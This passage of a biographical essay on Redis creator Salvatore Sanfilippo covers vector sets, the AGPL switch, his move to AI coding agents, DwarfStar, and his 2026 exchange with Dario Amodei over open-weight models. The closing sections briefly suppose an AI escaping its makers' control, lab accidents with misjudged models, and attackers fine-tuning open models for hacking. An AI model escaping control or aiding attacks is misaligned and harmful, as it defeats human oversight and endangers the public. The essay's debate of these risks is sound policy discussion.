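Simon Willison, a programmer with a widely read blog, was glad to see Sanfilippo back but still upset about the licence change. In *From where I left*, Willison (2024) called it a betrayal of the volunteers who had contributed to Redis. Sanfilippo replied on Hacker News that he could understand this, but that with BSD code "such value never gets lost". Anyone can fork the code, and the original project then has to offer something more to stay ahead. Valkey supports his claim that the value isn't lost, because the volunteers' code is still available there under the old terms. His reply addresses the sense of betrayal less well, because many people had given their time to Redis expecting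 it to stay open, even though the BSD licence allowed the company to make the change.

### Vector sets

While negotiating with Trollope, Sanfilippo had already begun designing, and then writing, a new data type of his own, so he was programming again before he had properly started as an evangelist.

Neural networks can turn a word, a picture or a description of a film into a vector (a list of numbers) called an embedding, so that similar things get similar numbers. A vector set stores items with their vectors and finds the ones most like a given item. Sanfilippo took the idea from the sorted set, but each item has hundreds of numbers instead of a single score, and programs search by similarity instead of by rank.

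His example in the December post is a set of 1,000 films. The command `VSIM top_1000_movies_imdb ELE "The Matrix" WITHSCORES` returns the films most similar to *The Matrix*. The first result is *The Matrix* itself, with a score of almost exactly 1, followed by *Ex Machina* at 0.868, *Akira* at 0.864 and *District 9* at 0.863. A score of 1 means that two vectors point the same way and 0 means that they point in opposite directions, so unrelated vectors score around 0.5. The differences between the films are small, with *Inception* in tenth place at 0.852.

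Comparing the query with every item in a large set would be slow, so Redis uses a structure called HNSW, which Willison (2025) traces to a 2016 paper by Malkov and Yashunin. HNSW links each item to similar ones, in several layers. The bottom layer holds every item, and each layer above holds fewer.

1. The search starts in the sparse top layer and keeps moving to a linked item that is closer to the query.
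2. When no link leads closer, it drops to the next layer and carries on from there.
3. In the bottom layer it keeps a list of the best items so far, and stops when the nearest one left to explore is further away than the worst on the list.

This can miss a close match, but it looks at only a small part of the set. Sanfilippo wrote his version from scratch because he wanted to tune every detail. Many implementations only mark a deleted item as gone and clean up later, since they can't find every link that points to it. He made all links run both ways, so Redis can remove an item at once, free its memory and reconnect its neighbours. In *Scaling HNSWs*, a post from later in 2025, he says that a set of millions of items still gives good results after 95% of them are deleted.

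The numbers take up a lot of memory because a vector often has between 300 and 3,000 of them, and each normally needs 4 bytes. By default Redis stores each number in 8 bits, or one byte. It finds the largest number in the vector, ignoring signs, and rescales them all to whole numbers between −127 and 127. The vector (0.8, −0.4, 0.1) becomes (127, −64, 16), and Redis keeps the 0.8 so it can convert back. To compare two vectors, it multiplies the whole numbers, which processors do quickly, and corrects the scale once at the end.

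Vectors then take a quarter of the space, and by antirez's measurements searches run almost four times as fast with practically the same results. The loss of precision is tiny. In one of his examples, a set of words stored this way, "banana" has a similarity to itself of 0.9998 instead of 1. Total memory use falls by less than a factor of four because the links stay the same size. Three million words with 300 numbers each take about 3 gigabytes, or 1 kilobyte per word, and the numbers account for only 300 bytes of that.

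Redis already had a search module that could index vectors, and antirez's colleagues didn't immediately see why it needed a separate data type for them. He argued that programmers who can handle the structure directly will find their own uses for it, such as a small set for every customer or one large set split across several machines. In the spring of 2025, he demonstrated a use that involved no AI by giving each Hacker News user a vector based on how often they used 350 common words. He found that when he split one person's comments between two invented accounts, the search usually matched them.

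In December he had said he would resist letting users filter results by other properties, such as a film's year. But vector sets had filters by the time he merged them into Redis on 2 April 2025. Colleagues had told him most users would need them, and he had found a way to check the filter condition during the search.

### The AGPL

Vector sets came out in Redis 8 on 1 May 2025. With that version the company also added a third licence, the AGPL, which requires anyone who offers a modified version over a network to give its users the source code. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition of open source, has approved the AGPL but not the SSPL.

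Sanfilippo had started arguing for the AGPL soon after he rejoined, and found that colleagues had been discussing it for a long time. He wrote that he could not take credit for the switch but hoped he had "contributed a little bit". In December he had objected to calling the SSPL closed, but he now said it had failed in practice because programmers did not accept it as open. He also had a personal reason for supporting the AGPL. He said he had written vector sets with such enthusiasm because he knew they were going to be open source, and that he was too old to start writing any other kind of software.

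## Writing about AI in 2025 and 2026

In May 2025 Sanfilippo still argued that human programmers were far ahead of LLMs. By July 2026 he thought most programmers should stop reading the code LLMs wrote for them. When he changed his mind, he usually described what he was building at the time, which makes his reasons fairly easy to examine.

### The bug that showed humans ahead

On 29 May 2025 Sanfilippo was fixing a bug in vector sets. Redis saves the links between a vector set's items along with the vectors, because recomputing them would take about 100 times as long. Every link should run both ways, but a damaged file might contain a link from A to B but not from B to A. If Redis then deletes B, it misses the link from A, and a later search can follow that link into memory Redis has already freed. The obvious fix was to check after loading that every link had a matching link back. With 20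 million vectors, this raised the loading time from 45 seconds to about 90.

antirez asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, then Google's best model, for a faster way. Gemini suggested sorting each item's links to speed up the lookup, and had nothing better to offer. He then thought of XOR, an operation on bits that gives zero when it combines a value with itself. The final version works like this:

1. Redis starts with a register of 128 zero bits.
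2. For each link, it takes the two items in a fixed order, so that A to B and B to A look the same. It adds the link's layer and a secret random number, and a hash function turns the result into 128 scrambled bits.
3. It combines those bits with the register using XOR.
4. If every link has its partner, every value has gone in twice and the register is back at zero. Any other result means that a partner is missing.

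His first version had no hash function. He suspected that unrelated links might cancel out by accident, and Gemini agreed, because memory addresses resemble one another. He concluded that people could still think of "strange and imprecise solutions" that LLMs missed, though he allowed that he might not have found this one without a "smart duck" to talk to, a reference to programmers' habit of explaining problems to a rubber duck to clarify their thinking. The check went into Redis. One bug can't settle much about human creativity, but it illustrates how he used LLMs at the time, when he came up with the ideas himself and used the model to look for flaws in them.

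### From pasting code to using agents

He turned this way of working into advice on 20 July 2025. He said a programmer should give the model all the relevant code and a "brain dump" that includes bad solutions that look good. He advised against coding agents, which are LLMs that edit files, run programs and correct their own work over many steps. He copied code by hand between his terminal and the model's website, so that he controlled what the model received and followed every change. He said that models working unsupervised on anything difficult wrote fragile, oversized programs. He promised to be "the first to switch" once agents did superb work.

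On 20 December antirez still did everything through the websites. Three weeks later he had switched. For most projects, antirez wrote on 11 January 2026, writing the code yourself was "no longer sensible", except for fun. He described four jobs that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had just done with him in hours instead of weeks:

- It taught linenoise, his library for editing text in a terminal, to handle UTF-8, the standard encoding for the world's scripts, and built an emulated terminal to test it.
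- It fixed Redis tests that failed only occasionally, repeating them until it could catch the fault.
- In five minutes it wrote a 700-line C library that runs a model for producing embeddings, only 15% slower than PyTorch.
- It reproduced his recent changes to Redis Streams, a data type for logs of events, in about 20 minutes. Those changes had taken him weeks.

The last job is the most striking, but Sanfilippo had already made the hard decisions in the design document he gave the agent. The job shows that writing code had become easy once somebody knew what to write.

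Willison was glad that someone had been "brave enough to say this" and noted that programmers argued about the post all day. Some replied that they enjoy writing the code itself, and that waiting for an agent and then checking its output is miserable. Sanfilippo had tried to answer them in advance, saying that he too loved writing software line by line, but that the "fire" that kept programmers up at night was building things, and they could now build more. That is true of him, but he can't know that it is true of everyone. Other programmers made the more practical objection that they discover a design's flaws while writing it out.

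### Automatic programming

On 31 January 2026 antirez named his method "automatic programming", meaning that a person steers the design throughout, sometimes down to a single function. He distinguished it from vibe coding, in which a person asks an AI for a program in general terms and takes no part in how the AI makes it. He did not object to vibe coding, which lets people without technical skills make their own tools, but he objected when people used the term for his own work. He considered the code his because the same model gives very different results depending on who guides it. He gave Redis as an example, saying that any competent systems programmer could have written its first version and that it succeeded because of the ideas in it.

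In February he tried an experiment with much less steering. Anthropic had reported that its model Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler with almost no guidance and no Internet access. Sanfilippo wondered why the model had been given no documentation either, since no programmer would work that way. He asked Claude Code to write an emulator for the Z80, a 1970s processor. One session collected documentation from the web. He deleted that session, in case it had seen other people's emulators, and started a new one that could not go online. He reports that within 30 minutes, without any help, the agent had written 1,200 lines of C that passed the most demanding Z80 test programs.

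The agent took ten more minutes to write an emulator for the ZX Spectrum, a home computer built around the same chip, and the emulator ran the game Jetpac. It could not load programs from a simulated cassette until Sanfilippo told the agent how to reorganise part of the code. He then asked fresh agents to search for signs of copying from existing emulators, and they found none. He admits that he never ran the obvious comparison, the same task without the documentation.

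He also defended people who use AI to rewrite existing programs under a different licence. In March he argued that copyright protects the code as written but leaves its ideas and behaviour free to copy, and that the programmers who now objected had cheered when the GNU project rewrote the Unix tools. He said AI had only made rewriting much easier. He thought a rewrite that added nothing new would have little lasting value.

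### Four months on arrays

Sanfilippo's largest piece of automatic programming for Redis was the array, a data type that stores values at numbered positions. The company Redis explains that reaching a given position in a list takes longer as the list grows, a hash has no positions, and the numbers in a sorted set are scores instead of addresses. An array gives almost direct access to a position, such as line 47 of a file.

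antirez spent January on the specification, at first by hand and then in discussion with LLMs. In the second month agents began writing the code while he reviewed it, and he realised that his design was wrong. He wanted a user to be able to store one value at position 293,842,948,324 without wasting memory. The array keeps its values in slices of 4,096 positions, and that position falls in slice number 71,739,001. A simple directory with an 8-byte pointer for every slice up to there would take more than 500 megabytes to hold one value. He added another level, a directory of directories, so that Redis creates only the parts it needs.

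This partly supports programmers who say they find design faults by writing code. He noticed the fault only after coding had begun, although an agent was writing much of the code.

He then read everything line by line, found many small inefficiencies and design errors, and rewrote many modules by hand and with AI. In the third month he stress-tested the result. While trying out uses for arrays, he stored text files in them and wanted to search the files, so he added a search command. He chose the pattern-matching library TRE because no search pattern can make it run out of time or memory. With GPT's help, he made TRE faster at searching for any of several words and fixed a few possible security holes.

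Sanfilippo thought he could have written an array type in four months without AI, but it would have been simpler. With AI he "ventured to a level of complexity" he would otherwise have skipped. That is hard to reconcile with his 2011 manifesto, which argued for simplicity. Leifer (2026), in *Redis and the Cost of Ambition*, asked why a project "in a bit of a crisis" was making such a massive change. The criticism is reasonable by the manifesto's standard. AI makes complicated code easier to write, but people who want to understand Redis by reading its code still have more to read.

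### DwarfStar

In May 2026 Sanfilippo released DwarfStar, or DS4, a program for running open-weight models on personal computers. Open-weight models have trained parameters that anyone can download and run. He built DwarfStar around DeepSeek v4 Flash, a Chinese model that he considered nearly as good as the best closed models.

Such a model is hard to fit into memory. Each layer of DeepSeek's model has many small networks called experts and a router that chooses a few of them for each token. The experts hold most of the parameters but can be stored at low precision with little harm. DwarfStar therefore stores their parameters in about 2 bits each and keeps the smaller, more sensitive parts, including the router, at 8 bits. The resulting file is 86 gigabytes, antirez wrote on Hacker News, so it fits on a laptop with 128 gigabytes of memory. On a fast laptop with that much memory, DwarfStar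 produces 35 to 40 tokens a second.

He also wrote a coding agent for it. When agents change a line, they usually repeat the old text to confirm that they are editing the right place. That wastes time on a slow local model, so his agent gives the line's number and a four-character checksum instead. If the line has since changed, the checksum doesn't match and the edit fails. Readers soon told him that others had done this before.

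DwarfStar was the first local program antirez used for serious work that he would normally have given to Claude or GPT. "AI is too critical to be just a provided service", he wrote on 15 May. But he built DwarfStar in a week of 14-hour days with GPT-5.5, a closed model, and said he couldn't have done it so fast without it.

### Should anyone read the code?

On 7 June, antirez admitted in *A new era for software testing* that AI-written code did not match the structure and economy of the best hand-written software, though he thought it was usually better than decent hand-written code. He hoped better testing would compensate for some of this. Before a new version of DwarfStar, he gave an agent a list of checks, such as running one model across two MacBooks, and told it to focus on what had changed.

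Five weeks later, on 13 July, antirez went further. He wrote that programmers should control the ideas in their software, but that for most projects reading the code was a poor use of time. He argued that nobody can properly review 5,000 lines a day. In his view, LLMs write good individual functions but are weaker at overall design, so he would ask the model how a part works and judge the answer. The hours saved could go into testing and new features.

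Matteo Collina, another programmer, asked about an apparent contradiction, since Sanfilippo had said he checked all the AI-written code in Redis. Sanfilippo replied that he did, but "out of respect for users", because many people will open those files and change them by hand. He thought the checking was mostly pointless by then. In his latest work, a change that halves the memory sorted sets need, he expected the newest models to find far more errors than he would. He would rather spend the time on a document explaining each data structure in plain language.

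His own experience gives some reason for caution. Months earlier, he had found design errors by reading the array code, even though it passed its tests. Stronger models had come out since, and he may be right that they catch such errors, but he offered a prediction about the sorted sets rather than a comparison.

On 25 July he compared the new job to that of Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, stopped writing most of its code early on, and directs the people who write it. Sanfilippo argued that many programmers could write a small kernel, but few could keep a huge project coherent for decades. The comparison implies that automatic programming takes talent and practice. In his 2020 farewell to Redis, he had complained that he never wanted to be a maintainer. He now thought the role easier with agents, because they answer quickly and there are fewer difficult personalities to handle.

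But Torvalds had learned to write kernels first, and Sanfilippo was unsure how beginners would gain the experience to judge a design. He thought they should still learn to program, perhaps by building a small interpreter or database, and doubted that checking an LLM's output would teach them much.

### From minimal risk to extinction

He explained the change in his view of AI's dangers less fully. On 23 March 2025 antirez wrote that AI helped him every day but had done little for human knowledge, apart from exceptions such as AlphaFold, Google's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. He thought the world might be better off without AI if it stayed at that level and only put people out of work. He wanted work on it to continue because of what it might later do for medicine and the climate. He added that existential risks were "real, though minimal".

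In August 2025 antirez wrote that investors assumed AI would create new business as earlier technologies had, but that if it replaced enough workers it might push humanity into a different economic system, possibly a better one. In January 2026 he said he was "scared about the centralization" of AI in a few companies, though open models, especially Chinese ones, were keeping up well enough for now. He was also worried about people who would lose their jobs, and urged readers to vote for governments willing to support them.

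His list of reflections for the end of 2025 closes with the sentence "The fundamental challenge in AI for the next 20 years is avoiding extinction." He gave no argument for it. Earlier in the list, he wrote that LLMs might reach AGI, meaning AI as capable as people across most kinds of work, without any fundamentally new idea. That may be why he now considered the main challenge to be a risk he had called minimal nine months earlier, but he didn't make the connection himself.

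### The argument with Amodei

He set out his view of the danger in full in July 2026, during a dispute over open-weight models. The Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 had nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of the cost, and the US government was considering restrictions. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an open letter dated 24 July, defended open-weight models. It had 235 signatories, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). Anthropic did not sign, and critics including the White House adviser David Sacks accused it of protecting its business, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports.

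Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a company post on 27 July. He wrote that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and that those without dangerous capabilities are "a public good". His main fear was that an authoritarian government, most likely China's, would build more powerful AI than the United States and use it for "permanent military superiority" or to repress its own people. This danger would be the same whether or not that government released the model. His second fear was that people would use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models would have serious alignment problems. He thought open weights might be riskier in these cases because developers can't easily monitor their use and "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn".

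Amodei therefore wanted to keep advanced chips from China, which he said "cannot build more powerful models than the US" without them. He also wanted to stop companies from training models on an industrial scale on the outputs of stronger ones, and to make safety testing mandatory for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Sanfilippo answered Amodei's post the next day. He agreed with parts of it and believed that AI "may be very dangerous in the near future", but considered open-weight models the mildest of the risks. He expected the first serious accident to happen inside a leading lab, while staff were testing a new model whose power they had misjudged. He cited a recent incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, as a harmless example of how this could happen. His reply was still the newest post on the antirez blog on 2 December 2026, although he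 kept publishing videos about AI and local models on YouTube (Scicolone, 2026, *Redis in the Wild*).

He also worried about leaks. A secret model is only a few terabytes of data, so one person with access and bad intentions could copy it. Companies usually release open models after testing them, when similar models have been available for a while, but a leaked model might be more powerful than anything the public had seen. This is a good argument for security inside labs, but it doesn't answer Amodei's point that nobody can recall a released model. It also overlooks that a thief may keep a stolen copy private, while a released model is available to everyone.

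On biological weapons, Sanfilippo noted that developers could leave dangerous branches of science out of a model's training. He thought this would be strong protection because a user couldn't fit the missing knowledge into a prompt. But people can also train an open model further, and in his next point he warns that attackers could do this to improve a model's hacking skills.

His point about defenders was that maintainers outside the AI companies' special security programmes can't find all the bugs they otherwise could, while determined attackers will get hold of strong models anyway. Madhavapeddy (2026) describes such a case in *Security scanning my own code with Scrutineer and local coding models*. He couldn't get a leading model without security restrictions, so he used an open one on his own computer to drive Scrutineer, a tool that scans code for security flaws. He found the tool "worryingly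 good at finding lots of bugs". Attackers can run the same model, though, and Amodei thought it at least as likely that broad access would help attackers more than defenders.

Sanfilippo had argued in April that running a weak model more times soon stops helping. He had tried weaker models on an OpenBSD bug that arises only when several flaws combine, and they never identified how the flaws fitted together. If he was right, maintainers need the best models, which are mostly closed, so open weights give them only part of what they need.

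Sanfilippo disagreed with Amodei most sharply about China, whose history he considered much less warlike than the West's. He doubted that China was more likely than the United States to use AI to lock in military dominance, and as a European he found the American government's hostility alarming. Some months earlier he had called China "a huge and shiny plan B" for Europe. He expected Chinese progress to continue with or without controls on chip exports, and asked whether Amodei meant to stop it by force. Amodei had claimed only that the controls would keep China behind, and had said that limited cooperation against biological weapons might be possible.

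Sanfilippo also wrote that, as far as he knew, no country had ever tried to make a technological lead permanent. That is too sweeping, since Britain banned exports of textile machinery for decades to protect its lead. He was less afraid of governments than of a few people making a virus or an AI escaping its makers' control, because governments need many people to agree before they do something terrible. He added that delay also does harm, because AI might have helped save patients who die in the meantime.

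Sanfilippo proposed an international safety organisation with experts from all over the world, recognised by the governments of the countries where the leading labs are based, so that no company could decide alone whether its model was safe. Amodei also wanted compulsory tests and said they would have to be global, including China, so the two agree more than the tone of the reply suggests. But Amodei's tests would take place before release, and the accident Sanfilippo feared could happen during testing. Sanfilippo also objected that a few chief executives were making choices for all of humanity "just because they have GPUs and money", and wrote that this was the first thing to fix.
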